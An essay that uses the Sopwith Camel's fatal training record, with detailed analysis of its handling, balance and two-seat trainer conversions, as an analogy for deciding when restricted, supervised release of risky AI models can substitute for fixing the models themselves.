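# The Sopwith Camel's training deaths as a precedent for restricted early access to dangerous AI

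## The Sopwith Camel, its pupils and the comparison with AI

The Sopwith Camel was a British single-seat biplane fighter of the First World War. It reached its first squadron, No. 4 of the Royal Naval Air Service, in June 1917, and the army's air arm, the Royal Flying Corps (RFC), began to receive it the same summer. Sopwith and its contractors built 5,490 Camels of all types. By the end of the war, Camel pilots had been credited with 1,294 victories. Hale notes in *Camels & Dolphins* (2016) that this figure is the basis for the Camel's standing as the war's pre-eminent fighter.

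It was also a bad aircraft for beginners. The designers had packed the engine, fuel, guns and pilot into the smallest space they could, so the Camel turned very quickly but was easy to lose control of. The historian J. M. Bruce, whom Hale quotes, called it "savagely unforgiving of incompetent handling". Many Camels went to training units, where inexperienced pilots lost control soon after take-off, too low to recover. The flying schools responded with a small number of two-seat Camels, in which an instructor could share the controls, but nobody redesigned the standard fighter to make it safe for beginners.

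AI companies now do something that looks similar. When a company finds that a new model is dangerous in some hands, it gives the model first to people it has selected or can watch, and leaves the model itself largely unchanged. The outcome of the Camel's case is on record, so we can use it to ask when that approach is good enough.

Two terms from flying come first. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, usually at low speed, and loses its lift. A spin is the descending rotation that follows if one wing has lost more lift than the other. Pilots practise spins on purpose, high up. One RAF pilot, recalling his first on the website RAF Jever, wrote that "suddenly the world becomes chaotic"; the usual exercise was to let the aircraft turn three times, start the recovery and then pull out of the dive that followed. All of that uses up height, and a pupil who has just left the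 ground has none to spare. (Why the Camel fell into spins so readily is a matter of its engine and its fuel tank, and needs its own explanation.)

### From the Avro to the Camel

Pupils learned to fly in two-seaters with dual control, a second set of flying controls that let an instructor demonstrate, correct or take over. The best known of these trainers was the Avro 504, a 1913 design. A.V. Roe and its sub-contractors built more than 8,000 of the wartime 504K version, according to the RAF Museum's *Avro 504K*.

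Dual control was crude in practice. *Training Machines*, from Wonders of World Aviation, describes lessons in 1916 in which the pupil usually sat in the passenger seat, rarely had his own instruments, and could hear his instructor only when one of them shut off the engine and shouted. He stayed in that seat until he flew alone. In January 1917 Major Robert Smith-Barry, who commanded a training squadron at Gosport on the south coast, ordered the instructor into the passenger seat and had every pupil train on the Avros first. Morley (2006), in *Earning Their Wings*, stresses that the Gosport method always put the pupil at the controls, and dates the RFC's compulsory course for instructors to July 1917. Morley thinks the method saved countless lives. Spruce (2023), in *Recruiting and Training the Royal Flying Corps*, is more sceptical and thinks the familiar story, that training was terrible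 until 1916 and Smith-Barry then rescued it, is far too simple.

Instructors thought the Avro a good introduction to the Camel because both aircraft had rotary engines, in which the cylinders spin with the propeller, according to Motor Sport's *The Avro 504*. But Spruce found a training group of four wings that did almost all its instruction in May and June 1918 on the R.E.8 and the D.H.6, and that could not equip its stations with Avros until September. The Motor Sport article therefore can't be right for the whole country when it describes the 504K as the sole training type from February 1918. The D.H.6 had an engine whose cylinders stayed still, so a pupil who went from that to a Camel would have had almost no experience of how a rotary behaved.

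The diary of Murton Campbell, an American who trained with the RFC, shows how quickly a pupil could reach the Camel. The online biography *Murton Llewellyn Campbell* quotes it at length. Campbell had his first real lesson on 18 December 1917, thirty-five minutes in a Maurice Farman Shorthorn, an old machine with its propeller at the back, and two days later judged himself ready to go solo. He first flew an Avro on 11 January 1918 and flew one alone four days later. On 25 January he moved to the Sopwith Pup, the Camel's gentler predecessor. By the end of the month he had twenty hours of solo flying, fourteen of them on Avros and four on Pups. On 12 February, eight weeks after his first real lesson, he flew a Camel and wrote that he "cannot say I am in love with the machine as yet". He left his last course unfinished, which he did not like, and five weeks after that Camel flight he was with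 a Camel squadron in France.

Official training grew longer. According to the RAF Museum's *First World War flying training*, the RFC began to expect at least fifteen hours' solo in early 1916, and the average was fifty by the Armistice. Spruce describes a fighter pilot's course in November 1918 that took ten or eleven months. The cadet spent about five months on drill, theory and guns before joining a flying unit. He then needed at least 25 hours of instruction on what the service called a "leading up" machine, and 35 hours in all before he passed his second stage. Only five of those 35 hours had to be on the type he would fly in war. He then went to a fighting school for three weeks.

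The pupil could get none of this instruction in the Camel, which had one seat and one set of controls. A pilot's first solo on type is his first flight alone in a particular model of aircraft. In a two-seater, it comes after several flights with someone who can take over. In a single-seater, it is his first flight in that model at all. Wonders of World Aviation adds that training on two-seat service types was not much better for a long time. Even in 1917, pupils flew them alone without ever having handled their controls, usually after a short ride in the observer's seat.

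On 9 May 1918 Thomas Baker, a pupil with an Australian training squadron, flew a Camel for the first time. He took off at 2.20 in the afternoon, flew circuits of the aerodrome for an hour and ten minutes, and wrote "Solo" in the passenger column of his logbook. Before this flight he had spent 44 hours and 15 minutes in the air, 32 hours and 45 minutes of that alone, according to the totals in the Australian War Memorial's *Logbook of Thomas Charles Richmond Baker*. He had therefore flown with another person for eleven and a half hours, but never in a Camel. Two-seat Camels existed by then, but there were few of them.

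Instructors could still give pupils advice before they took off. The magazine Model Flying quotes what Victor Yeates, who later wrote the war novel *Winged Victory*, was told just before his first Camel flight. He should hold on a little left rudder against the pull of the engine, and for the rest: "Don't get wind up [take fright], and you'll be quite happy." Yeates called the first flight a terrible ordeal. Norman Macmillan, who flew Camels in combat and then ran advanced training on them, was calmer. He thought a pupil who could fly the Avro properly could take off in a Camel and fly it straight with confidence. Macmillan was writing notes to help instructors prepare nervous pupils, so he had reason to be reassuring. But he also reckoned that an average pilot would need upwards of twenty hours on the Camel to feel thoroughly at home in it, at least four times the official minimum of November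 1918.

The single seat is still a problem for anyone who flies a Camel. In May 2017 a test pilot made the first flight of a newly built one at Old Warden, an airfield in Bedfordshire, and described it in Vintage Aviation Echo. He went up alone, as Baker had. He had already flown the Pup, the Sopwith Triplane and the Camel's successor, the Snipe, and had gathered a box file of notes, including Macmillan's. He opened the throttle slowly and planned the flight so that he would not need to make a climbing right turn until he knew the aircraft better.

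### What the terms mean for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Many now work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent asked to repair a program may read the files, change them, run the tests and try again, without anyone approving each step.

Restricted release means giving a model only to users the developer has selected or vetted, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. Supervised access means that someone watches the model being used and can stop or correct the system or its user in time. The flying schools did both. Pupils flew the Camel only after hours on easier aircraft, and the two-seat conversion put an instructor within reach of the stick.

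A capability limit restricts what a system can do for a given user without changing the underlying system. AI developers impose such limits largely through safeguards, the filters and refusals around a model that block or divert dangerous requests. A fix changes the system itself to remove or reduce the hazard for every user. A different fuel tank or a larger tail on every Camel would have been a fix, if it worked. For an AI model, a fix would be something like training that removes the dangerous ability or the tendency to misbehave. The distinction is less clear for AI than for aircraft, because developers train refusals into the model itself. If a user with the right wording can still get the dangerous answer, the model still has the ability, and the refusal counts as a safeguard.

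When a company restricts a model because some users might misuse it, the user corresponds to the pupil and the model to the Camel. But if the worry is that an agent will do damage by itself, the agent is the pupil and the human is the instructor. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the other.

This comparison is an analogy, and there is no evidence that any AI laboratory drew on the Camel's history when deciding who should get a model first. Looser comparisons with aviation are common. An article in Breaking Defense, for instance, urges AI developers to learn from how military test pilots reduced their risks, while granting that neural networks are less predictable than flight-control logic. The Camel's history can suggest what to look for in decisions about access to AI, but it can't prove anything about them.

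### Five tests

Supervision plus a capability limit may be able to replace a fix, or may only be a stopgap until a fix exists. The answer will differ from case to case, depending on five factors.

1. Who is harmed by a mistake? A pupil who spun a Camel into the ground usually killed himself, and he had some idea of what he was getting into. Campbell wrote of flying it "even tho' it has a bad reputation", a few days after two fellow Americans had died in crashes at his school. Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers harms patients who have never heard of the model. A user can accept a risk to himself. He can't accept one for them, so an arrangement that leaves the hazard in place has more to justify when outsiders bear it.

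2. Does skill remove the hazard? If Macmillan was right about the twenty hours, then each pilot needed watching only for a while and afterwards did not. The school never finished its work, since new pupils kept arriving, but for any one pilot the supervision really did stand in for a fix. With deliberate misuse, skill works in the opposite direction, because a better hacker gets more out of the same model.

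3. Can a supervisor step in fast enough? An instructor with his own stick can correct a pupil within a second or two, and close to the ground even that may be too slow. A reviewer who reads an agent's log the next morning can learn from it, and can punish or retrain, but whatever the agent did has already happened.

4. Does the limit hold? Model Flying mentions notes from the period that told pilots not to turn right below 1,000 feet until they knew the Camel thoroughly. That limit lasted exactly as long as the pupil remembered it. A limit built into the machine is sturdier. Then again, no pupil was trying to get into a spin, whereas some users of AI models work hard at getting past the safeguards, and they can try as often as they like.

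5. Was a fix available, and at what cost? Sopwith knew another way to arrange the aircraft. The Pup and the Triplane carried their fuel close to the point of balance, and the test pilot in Vintage Aviation Echo finds the reasons for changing this "difficult to fathom". But some of what made the Camel dangerous also made it good at its job, and a safer Camel might have been a worse fighter in the middle of a war. With AI models the trouble may be that nobody yet knows how to make the fix. Supervision can then buy time, but the time is worth something only if people use it to look for one.

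## Why the Camel spun in inexperienced hands

Many First World War fighters had rotary engines, but few got the Camel's reputation. The Camel combined a powerful rotary, which needed a delicate adjustment just after take-off, with a small tail and a fuel tank behind the pilot. A practised pilot could manage all of these at once, but a pupil on his first flight had to think about each one in very little time.

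### The engine as a gyroscope

In a rotary engine, the cylinders spin with the propeller and only the crankshaft stays still. Rotaries gave a lot of power for their weight, cooled well on the ground and were simple and reliable, according to *Calibrated Camel*, a magazine column about the aircraft. Their spinning mass also acted as a large gyroscope in the nose. The Clerget, the engine in many Camels, weighed 381 lb and turned at up to 1,200 revolutions a minute, according to Model Flying.

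When a force tilts a spinning mass, the mass responds as if the force had been applied a quarter-turn further round in the direction of spin. This is called gyroscopic precession. From the pilot's seat, the Camel's engine turned clockwise, like the hands of a clock facing him. When he raised the nose, he in effect pushed the bottom of the engine forward, at six o'clock. A quarter-turn further round is nine o'clock, so the engine responded as if he had pushed its left side forward, and the nose swung to the right.

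The other cases work the same way. A right turn pushes the clock forward at nine, and the effect comes at twelve, so the nose drops. A left turn pushes it forward at three, and the effect comes at six, so the nose rises. Lowering the nose makes it swing left. The test pilot who flew the new Camel in 2017 reported in Vintage Aviation Echo that when the tail came up during his take-off run, which lowered the nose, the aircraft swung slightly to the left before he could correct it.

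How strong was the effect? For a turn at right angles to the engine's shaft, the formula is:

moment = moment of inertia × engine speed × turn rate

The moment is the twisting effect on the airframe. The moment of inertia depends on how much mass is spinning and how far it lies from the shaft. The Clerget weighed 381 lb, or about 173 kg. If all of that mass spun and behaved like a ring of metal 0.35 m from the shaft, its moment of inertia would be 173 × 0.35², or about 21 kg m². An engine speed of 1,200 revolutions a minute is about 126 radians a second. A brisk turn of 30 degrees a second, which takes the aircraft through a full circle in twelve seconds, is about 0.52 radians a second. Multiplying the moment of inertia by these two speeds gives a moment of roughly 1,400 newton-metres.

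The least certain part of this estimate is the assumed radius. A radius of 0.30 m would give about 1,000 newton-metres, and 0.40 m would give about 1,800. The calculation also includes the crankshaft, which did not spin, and omits the propeller, which did. But the order of magnitude is probably right, and it is large for such a small aircraft. In a right turn, 1,400 newton-metres pulls the nose down about as hard as two 70 kg men hanging one metre in front of the point of balance. Together, the men would weigh about a fifth as much as the loaded Camel.

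The pilot had to cancel this precession with his tail surfaces, which rely on airflow for their force. At half the airspeed, a given movement of the controls produces about a quarter of the force, but the precession is unchanged if engine speed and turn rate stay the same. The test pilot therefore expected the worst conditions to be high power and low airspeed, as during take-off and the initial climb. A former Camel pilot quoted by Weapons and Warfare wrote that an unwary pilot could run out of rudder in sudden changes of direction. He added that learners regarded the gyroscopic effect as "a species of black magic", but that their fear faded once they took the trouble to understand it.

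### The right-hand turn

The best modern evidence on how the Camel turned comes from Javier Arango, an American collector who flew a series of tests in a reproduction Camel with a period rotary engine and a data recorder. *Summary of essay by Javier Arango on Sopwith Camel handling characteristics* quotes his unpublished account at length. Wanttaja attended Arango's lecture at the Museum of Flight in Seattle and posted a report of it.

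Arango first tried to turn left using only the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that bank the wings. By the time the Camel had banked 30 degrees, its nose had swung 30 degrees to the right. Arango blamed the hinges, which Sopwith had put on the lower edge of the ailerons. Whenever an aileron went down, a wide gap opened, and the drag from the gap pulled the nose the wrong way. (Sopwith moved the hinge on its later designs, according to Wanttaja.) A Camel pilot therefore had to start his turns with the rudder.

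With left rudder alone, the Camel's nose went left and rose, the wings banked to 30 degrees, and the aircraft settled into what Arango called a very nice turn. With right rudder, the nose dived and the bank never got past 20 degrees, though he had expected the same turn in the other direction. He wrote that an aircraft yawing quickly with too little bank is on its way to a spin, and that with its nose down it may also enter a spiral in which the speed builds up dangerously.

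A beginner who saw the nose drop would naturally, but wrongly, pull the stick back. Pulling back raises the nose towards the pilot's head, and precession then swings it to his right. With the wings level, the nose only swings along the horizon. But with the right wing down, the pilot's right points partly at the ground, so the nose drops further, and he makes it worse by pulling harder. Wanttaja describes this as the trap that put novices into a tight spiral, and Arango thought it explained many of the accidents.

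The pilot had to apply left rudder to hold the nose up while the aircraft turned right. Arango admitted that this surprised him. It would have surprised most pupils too, and their earlier training may not have helped. Arango also owned an Avro 504K, the standard trainer, and its instrument panel had a placard on how to turn left but none on how to turn right. Wanttaja says this was because pupils were not supposed to turn right without an instructor. If many schools had that rule, a pupil could reach the Camel with very little solo practice at right turns, which were more likely to kill him than left turns.

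The elevators, which raise and lower the nose, were also very light. Model Flying reports that a pilot could turn tightly by moving the top of the stick about two inches sideways and three inches back. Notes from the period warned against pulling further, because a sharp pull can stall the wing even at high speed.

Arango thought precession got too much blame. He told the aviation writer Peter Garrison that it was "barely perceptible" and that a pilot could mostly ignore it. He attributed the accidents to pilots not knowing the aircraft well enough, having too much to attend to, and using the wrong combination of rudder and elevator.

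Arango's results call for caution because his test turns were fairly gentle. A full circle took him 16 seconds in either direction, or 22.5 degrees a second, and Garrison suspected that he was keeping clear of the stall for safety. A pilot who flies a Fokker triplane with a rotary engine replied to the summary that gyroscopic forces are almost imperceptible in easy flying but play a huge role when he flies it as a fighter. He can turn half a circle to the right in about four seconds, twice Arango's rate. Since the gyroscopic moment is proportional to the turn rate, a Camel turning that fast would have faced about 2,100 newton-metres on the same assumptions as before, compared with about 1,000 in Arango's turns.

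The other reason is that Arango's own recordings showed him using quite different control movements for left and right turns. The size of the difference surprised him, because he knew the Camel so well that he was correcting for the precession without noticing. That fits his claim that unfamiliarity killed people, but not the claim that a pupil could have disregarded the effect.

### Fuel and balance

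The precession was at least the same on every flight. The Camel's balance changed as it burned its fuel.

If a gust raises the nose of a stable aircraft, the nose comes back down without any help from the pilot. The extra lift from the gust acts, in effect, at a fixed place called the neutral point. In a stable aircraft, this point is behind the centre of gravity, so the extra lift raises the tail and lowers the nose. The strength of the correction is the extra lift multiplied by the distance between the two points, so it weakens as the centre of gravity moves back. When the two points coincide, there is no correction. If the centre of gravity moves behind the neutral point, the extra lift pushes the nose up and the disturbance grows.

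The Pup and the Triplane carried their fuel near the centre of gravity, so they kept their balance as they burned it. The Camel's tanks were behind the pilot, so its centre of gravity moved forward as they emptied. According to the test pilot in Vintage Aviation Echo, the centre of gravity was 13 inches behind a fixed reference point, or datum, with full tanks and 8.8 inches behind it with empty tanks. These were the rearmost and forward limits allowed. As a percentage of the wing's average width from front to back, the shift was from about 34 to 27 per cent.

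The Camel also had a less effective tail than the Pup. Engineers compare tails by tail volume, which is the area of the horizontal tail multiplied by its distance from the centre of gravity and scaled to the size of the wing. Fin volume is the equivalent for the vertical surfaces. The Camel had about 75 per cent of the Pup's tail volume and 85 per cent of its fin volume. The smaller tail moved the neutral point forward, while the fuel moved the centre of gravity back towards it, and both changes made the Camel less stable. A small tail is also worse at damping a swing once it has begun.

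As a result, pilots had to correct the Camel constantly. Garrison, in *When the Nose of a Camel Starts to Wander*, writes that the nose was always starting to drift up or down, and that after a harrowing first few hours pilots kept the aircraft steady as unconsciously as a cyclist balances. Arango tested this by raising the nose ten degrees and letting go of the stick. A modern aircraft's nose would go down and up a few times and settle. The Camel's nose dropped about two degrees, rose to fifteen, paused and continued to twenty-five, when, according to Wanttaja, Arango "chickened out" and took over.

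He did this with a partly filled tank and the centre of gravity at about 31 per cent. Full tanks would have moved it three points further back and made the Camel even less stable. Pupils normally took off in that condition, because their tanks were full. By the end of a long flight the Camel had become nose-heavy, and the test pilot notes that there was sometimes not enough control left to get the tail down for a proper landing.

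Instability alone did not make an aircraft deadly to beginners, though. The same test pilot said the Pup was also unstable in pitch, yet its pilots found it delightful. The Pup had a bigger tail, a centre of gravity that hardly moved and an 80-horsepower engine, while the Camel he flew had 75 per cent more power.

### From take-off to the ground

The accident that gave the Camel its reputation in the training units began with an ordinary take-off.

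The pupil's Camel was tail-heavy because its tanks were full, and the rigging made this worse. According to Model Flying, riggers set the angles of the wings and tail so that the aircraft would fly roughly level with little effort at around 12,000 feet in the middle of a patrol, when some of the fuel had gone. On takeoff, the pilot had to hold the stick well forward to raise the tail, and he had to keep pushing once he was in the air. If he took his hand off the stick, the Camel "would rear right up with a terrific jerk", according to Victor Yeates, quoted in a reader's reply to an extract from Tallman's *Flying The Old Planes* (1973).

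The pilot also had to set two levers correctly to run the Clerget engine. One worked much like a throttle, and the other, the fine adjustment, set the mixture of fuel and air. If the mixture had too much fuel, the engine could cut out. J. M. Bruce, whom Hale quotes, wrote that the fine adjustment had to be altered soon after take-off and that inexperienced pilots could not react quickly enough. Air & Space Forces Magazine also attributes many of the training accidents to this adjustment.

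Adjusting the mixture lever doesn't sound hard, and a writer quoted in the online discussion *sopwith camel* wondered why schools couldn't simply teach it on the ground. The quotation is unattributed and isn't strong evidence, but the question is fair. Pupils probably did know about the lever. They had to remember it, find it and move it by the right amount while pushing the stick forward, holding some left rudder and listening to an engine they had never flown behind. If they got it wrong, the engine might take a while to recover. After the 2017 flight, the test pilot's Clerget was idling roughly because the mixture was too rich, and took about thirty seconds to clear. A Camel climbed at about 1,000 feet a minute, so a pupil was only 500 feet up thirty seconds after takeoff.

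A small wind-driven pump kept up the air pressure that fed fuel to the engine, and the test pilot did not know if it would work in flight. If it failed, the engine would lose power before he had the height or the spare attention to find out why. He had the ground crew signal him to pump up the pressure by hand just before his take-off run, so that it would last as long as possible. Even with his experience, he did not want to have to diagnose an engine problem close to the ground.

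When the engine faltered, the pupil had little speed to spare. Frank Tallman, who restored an original Camel and flew it often, climbed at 60 mph and found that it stalled at 35 to 40. With the nose up and the power gone, a light biplane covered in struts and wires loses 20 mph quickly. The pilot had to lower the nose at once. The nose of a tail-heavy Camel would not drop on its own, and a pupil looking down at his levers might not notice the danger. If he was still holding the left rudder he had needed against the engine's pull, he was probably also flying slightly sideways. One wing would then stall before the other, and the Camel would spin.

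Some pilots made an engine failure worse by turning back towards the aerodrome. In a passage that Model Flying quotes, Yeates describes a pilot whose engine cut out at 50 feet. He turned back when he should have gone straight on, and tried to hold the nose up until he had finished the turn. He lost flying speed and fell into a spin, and the Camel hit the ground after half a turn of the spin.

The passage comes from Yeates's 1934 novel, *Winged Victory*, so it can't count as an accident report, but Yeates had flown Camels himself. He went to France in February 1918 with about twelve hours of dual instruction and fifty-three hours solo, the last thirteen on Camels. His biographer, Gordon Atkin, compared the novel with Yeates's flying log and confirmed that many of the flying scenes had happened to him.

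### How vicious were the spins?

Norman Macmillan was as reassuring about spins as about first flights, and his account contradicts the Camel's reputation as a killer. He wrote that recovery was simple. The pilot let the stick go slightly forward of neutral and centred the rudder. A right-hand spin then stopped in less than half a turn, and a left-hand one took a little more. The 2017 test pilot also found the Camel's stall "benign" and could hold the stick fully back.

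But the test pilot's conditions differed from the pupil's. He climbed to 3,000 feet before trying a stall and set the engine to about 600 revolutions a minute, half its full speed, which also halved the precession for any given swing of the nose. He had taken off with the centre of gravity 11.28 inches behind the datum, some way forward of the full-tank limit, and had burned more fuel since. The pupil stalled within a few hundred feet of the ground, with the centre of gravity close to that limit and an engine that might suddenly go from full power to failing.

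Whether a pilot survived a spin depended mostly on altitude. Macmillan's recovery took about half a turn, and the pilot then had to pull out of the dive. The man in Yeates's story hit the ground after only half a turn. Both accounts can be true of the same aircraft, because a Camel could come out of a spin quickly and still kill everyone who spun it at 50 feet. Model Flying says that recovering from even a stall off a left-hand turn, without a full spin, took 100 to 200 feet.

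A pilot with plenty of height could survive a much worse recovery than Macmillan's. In March 1918 Lieutenant P. K. Schafer, an Australian, was trying to escape three German fighters when his Camel flicked into a spin. His squadron had been climbing to 16,000 feet. According to Weapons and Warfare, he fell 10,000 feet before regaining control, then flew home with sixty-two bullet holes in the aircraft.

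Even after this comparison, some of the Camel's bad reputation seems deserved. Tallman found that in a stall the nose dropped "frighteningly fast and hard to the right". He regained control quickly, as Macmillan said he would, but lost a surprising amount of height. His Le Rhône engine may have made a difference, and he doesn't mention how much power he was using. Chuck Wentworth, who flew both Arango's Camels and his Fokker triplane, thought the Camel's stall was less forgiving. So the Camel seems to have entered a spin more readily than other fighters, though a pilot who knew the recovery procedure and had enough height could get out easily.

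### What the instability was good for

Yeates thought this same instability "gave Camels their good qualities of quickness in manoeuvre". A stable aircraft resists changes of direction, because the forces that correct for a gust also work against the pilot. Some pilots had complained that Sopwith's earlier 1½ Strutter was too stable for a dogfight. The Camel offered much less resistance. It was also easier to turn because its heaviest parts were packed into about seven feet of fuselage, and a compact mass is easier to swing round than one that is spread out.

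Tallman's Camel, which was slightly tail-heavy, looped in a smaller circle and less time than any other aircraft of the period that he had flown. Model Flying reports that a Camel could make three turns to the right while a German Albatros D.V made two. Arango's times for left and right turns were equal. At least for steady, level turns, this refutes pilots' story that the Camel was so much quicker to the right that a man who wanted to go 90 degrees left would go 270 degrees right.

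If the pilot turned hard right and pulled the stick back without trying to stay level, the nose plunged and the Camel spiralled down. Wanttaja says that no German aircraft could follow this manoeuvre and that an experienced pilot recovered from it easily. The same spiral killed pupils who entered it by accident and were too low to recover.

Camel pilots could not easily have done without the aircraft's ability to turn quickly. The Camel was slow, with a top speed of 113 mph at 10,000 feet, and Yeates complained that it could catch an enemy only by surprise and could not get away from one. Its pilots could seldom refuse a fight, so they had to be able to win one by turning.

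The needs of combat explain only part of the hazard, though. The light elevators and low stability helped a pilot in combat, but the ailerons that pulled the nose the wrong way and the mixture control that needed adjusting just after take-off did not. The fuel tank's position is harder to classify. Packing the weight close together made the Camel agile, but the Pup was agile too, and its balance hardly changed as it burned fuel.

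## Dual control and a smaller tank instead of a redesign

The best-known account of the two-seat Camel's origin is by Lieutenant-Colonel Louis Strange, who served at the Central Flying School at Upavon, Wiltshire, from April 1917 to March 1918 and was its assistant commandant. In his memoir *Recollections of an Airman* (1933), which Weapons and Warfare quotes, he wrote that Camels "continually spun down out of control" when pupils first flew them solo, "in spite of all the care we took".

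Strange turned to Lieutenant Morgan, who managed the school's workshops. They replaced the main fuel tank in several Camels with a smaller one and used the space to fit dual control. Strange flew the first conversion himself, with Morgan as his passenger, before any pupil went up in it.

Strange presumably used "care" to mean the hours on easier aircraft and the advice before take-off, both of which other schools also gave. The second set of controls meant an instructor could also help the pupil in the air.

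### Dates, numbers and seats

The workshops put the second cockpit directly behind the pilot's seat, where the main tank had been. They also took off the guns, though they sometimes left the hump that had covered them. If instructors followed the Gosport method and took the passenger seat, the pupil in front would have had the same view and engine levers as in the single-seater.

Strange must have done this between the summer of 1917, when the first Camels reached the squadrons, and March 1918, when he left Upavon. Model Flying dates the two-seater to late 1917 or early 1918. A photograph caption on aviadejavu.ru narrows this a little by putting the trainer's introduction after "these flying notes", which are probably Norman Macmillan's. Macmillan wrote his notes while running advanced training, after five months of combat in Camels. The RFC had no Camels in France until June 1917, so he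 could hardly have written them before about December.

Nobody seems to have counted the two-seaters. Strange wrote of "several" at his own school, Weapons and Warfare adds that other flying establishments made their own, and Hale refers to a "small quantity". Photographs identify at least three by serial number:

- B3801 appears in Media Storehouse's *Sopwith 1F Camel two-seat trainer*, which dates the picture to about 1918. Sopwith built this aircraft in the same batch as B3941, which was with a squadron by August 1917. B3801 therefore probably left the factory as an ordinary fighter, before the two-seater existed.
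- B6801 was "one of few" Camels rebuilt with two seats, according to the caption of *Aircraft Photo of B6801* (2022).
- F1946 was at Leighterton in Gloucestershire on 19 January 1919, two months after the Armistice. The Australian War Memorial's *Rear view of a two seater Sopwith Camel aircraft, Serial F1946* places it with No. 5 (Training) Squadron of the Australian Flying Corps.

Hale and History of War's *Sopwith F.1 Camel* both say that the two-seaters were "produced", which suggests a factory order, but History of War's long list of production contracts includes no batch of trainers. Strange described a workshop job, and Wonders of World Aviation says that repair shops at training aerodromes often converted single-seaters in this way. The two-seat Camel was probably a local modification that spread from station to station, which would explain why nobody kept a total. The RAF had 2,548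 ordinary Camels at the end of October 1918, excluding the naval version, so even a few dozen two-seaters would have been a small share.

### What the smaller tank was for

The big tank was in the way of a second set of controls, and Strange said the smaller one "enabled us to fit in dual control".

The smaller tank limited how far pupils could fly, but Strange did not give that as his aim, and such a capability limit would have been a poor precaution. A standard Camel could fly about 300 miles, which took more than two and a half hours even at full speed. A tank a third of the size would still have allowed most of an hour, and a pupil could crash much sooner. Cadet Cecil Watts took off from Leighterton on his first Camel flight at 8.50 on the morning of 3 September 1918. Thirteen minutes later he lost control in a steep right-hand turn and spun into the ground, according to McGuiness in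 *Sopwith Camel C D E F Series*.

Another popular explanation is that the smaller tank moved the centre of gravity forward and so made the Camel more stable. Taking petrol out from behind the pilot would indeed do that. But Strange then put a person where the petrol had been, and the two weigh about the same. Model Flying gives the main tank's capacity as 24 gallons, and an imperial gallon of petrol weighs about 7.2 lb:

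24 × 7.2 = 173 lb

That is roughly the weight of a man in flying clothes. Taking out the old tank saved some weight, but the second seat and controls and the petrol in the new tank added some. Removing the guns from the front of the aircraft moved the centre of gravity further back. On these figures, a two-seater's centre of gravity at takeoff was about where a single-seater's was with full tanks, at the rear limit.

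The figure for the main tank may be wrong. Model Flying also says that the Camel carried about 266 lb of petrol behind the pilot, which would be 37 gallons, but the main tank and the four-gallon reserve add up to only 28. If 266 lb is right and the reserve was four gallons, the main tank held about 237 lb, and a 170 lb man would have been 67 lb lighter than the petrol he replaced. A little over nine gallons in the new tank would have made up the difference if that tank was in much the same place. The centre of gravity would not have moved forward by much in either case.

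The two-seater also stayed tail-heavy for longer. In the single-seater, the centre of gravity moved forward by as much as 4.2 inches as the tanks emptied. In the two-seater, the instructor's weight stayed constant, so only burning the petrol in the small tank could shift it. Wonders of World Aviation describes the same problem in converted single-seaters generally, though it calls the arrangement "better than nothing". Small tanks made up for the added load but not always for the changed centre of gravity, so the controls did not always feel exactly as they would in an ordinary single-seater.

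A school could have moved the centre of gravity forward much more easily by half-filling the standard tank. The 2017 test pilot's two limits, 13 inches behind the datum with full tanks and 8.8 with empty ones, allow an estimate of the effect. If the loaded aircraft weighed 1,482 lb and carried 202 lb of petrol, the petrol must have been about 40 inches behind the datum. Leaving out 12 gallons, or 86 lb, would have brought the centre of gravity forward to about 11.4 inches. Starting from 266 lb of petrol gives almost the same answer. The test pilot made his first take-off at 11.28 inches.

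He also wrote in Vintage Aviation Echo that keeping the engine to about 1,100 revolutions a minute and the speed below about 100 mph made the Camel somewhat more predictable, and still left enough performance for air displays. That would also have been enough for a pupil's first circuits. Any school could have limited the capability of all its Camels by part-filling the tanks and restricting power, without needing a workshop. There is no evidence that any did, although an instructor could have given such an order orally, which might have left no record.

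### What the instructor could correct

With his own stick and rudder, an instructor could show the pupil things that were hard to explain on the ground. He could take off while the pupil rested his hands on the controls and felt how far forward the stick had to go. At a safe height, he could turn right and let the pupil feel how much left rudder kept the nose up. If the pupil pulled back when the nose dropped, as most beginners would, the instructor could stop him before the turn became a spiral. He could also spin the aircraft on purpose and have the pupil practise the recovery, so that the pupil was not alone in his first Camel spin.

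Engine trouble after take-off was harder to deal with. The instructor first had to lower the nose, which he could do with the stick alone. To fix the fault he also needed the mixture lever, and it is not clear that the workshops fitted a second one. If they did not, he could prevent the stall but had to rely on the pupil, shouting to him if necessary, to get the engine running properly again. Very close to the ground, he had to act before the wing stalled, and no instructor could have recovered from the spin in Yeates's story.

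But an instructor could drill the pupil to land straight ahead after an engine failure. One single-seat Camel, C101, shows how much this mattered. McGuiness records that its engine failed just after take-off on training flights from Minchinhampton on 2 June and 2 August 1918, with a different pilot each time. Both pilots landed straight ahead. One bounced the Camel onto its nose and the other ran into a parked aircraft, but McGuiness mentions no injuries. The workshops repaired C101 each time, and it then went to Leighterton, where Watts was killed in it.

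After dual instruction, the pupil still had to fly the standard single-seater alone, with no one else to correct his mistakes. It carried fuel behind him, where the instructor had sat in the two-seater, so its balance changed more during the flight. But the two aircraft were probably most alike at take-off, when both were tail-heavy. Take-off was also the most dangerous part of the flight, so dual instruction probably helped most there.

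Many pupils never got that help. Second Lieutenant Sydney Fry, who already had his wings, made his first Camel flight at Leighterton on 25 August 1918, practising glides and turns at low altitude. The engine choked during a turn, the Camel spun, and Fry was killed 500 yards from the aerodrome. Watts, in the same training squadron, No. 8, died nine days later. If McGuiness's phrase "first Camel flight" is literal, neither man had flown in a two-seat Camel before, though Strange had left Upavon at least five months earlier. F1946 was at Leighterton the following January with a different squadron, but it is unknown whether the aerodrome had a two-seater in the summer of 1918.

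### What Sopwith could have changed

Dual control left the standard Camel as it was. Sopwith had already used most of the likely fixes on other designs.

One was an adjustable tailplane, which let pilots of the Triplane and the 1½ Strutter change the angle of the whole horizontal tail to suit the aircraft's balance. History of War notes that Sopwith gave the Camel a fixed tailplane instead. With an adjustable one, a pupil could have set the tail before take-off to carry the load he otherwise had to hold with the stick. The nose would then have been less likely to rear up if he turned his attention from the stick to the mixture.

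An adjustable tailplane would not have made the Camel stable, however. It changes the attitude at which the forces on the aircraft balance, but if a gust disturbs an unstable aircraft, the disturbance still grows. For this reason the 2017 test pilot thought a trimming device would have been an "unnecessary encumbrance" on the unstable Pup. The Camel had more use for one because its centre of gravity moved much further, but it would also have been one more control that a pupil could set wrongly.

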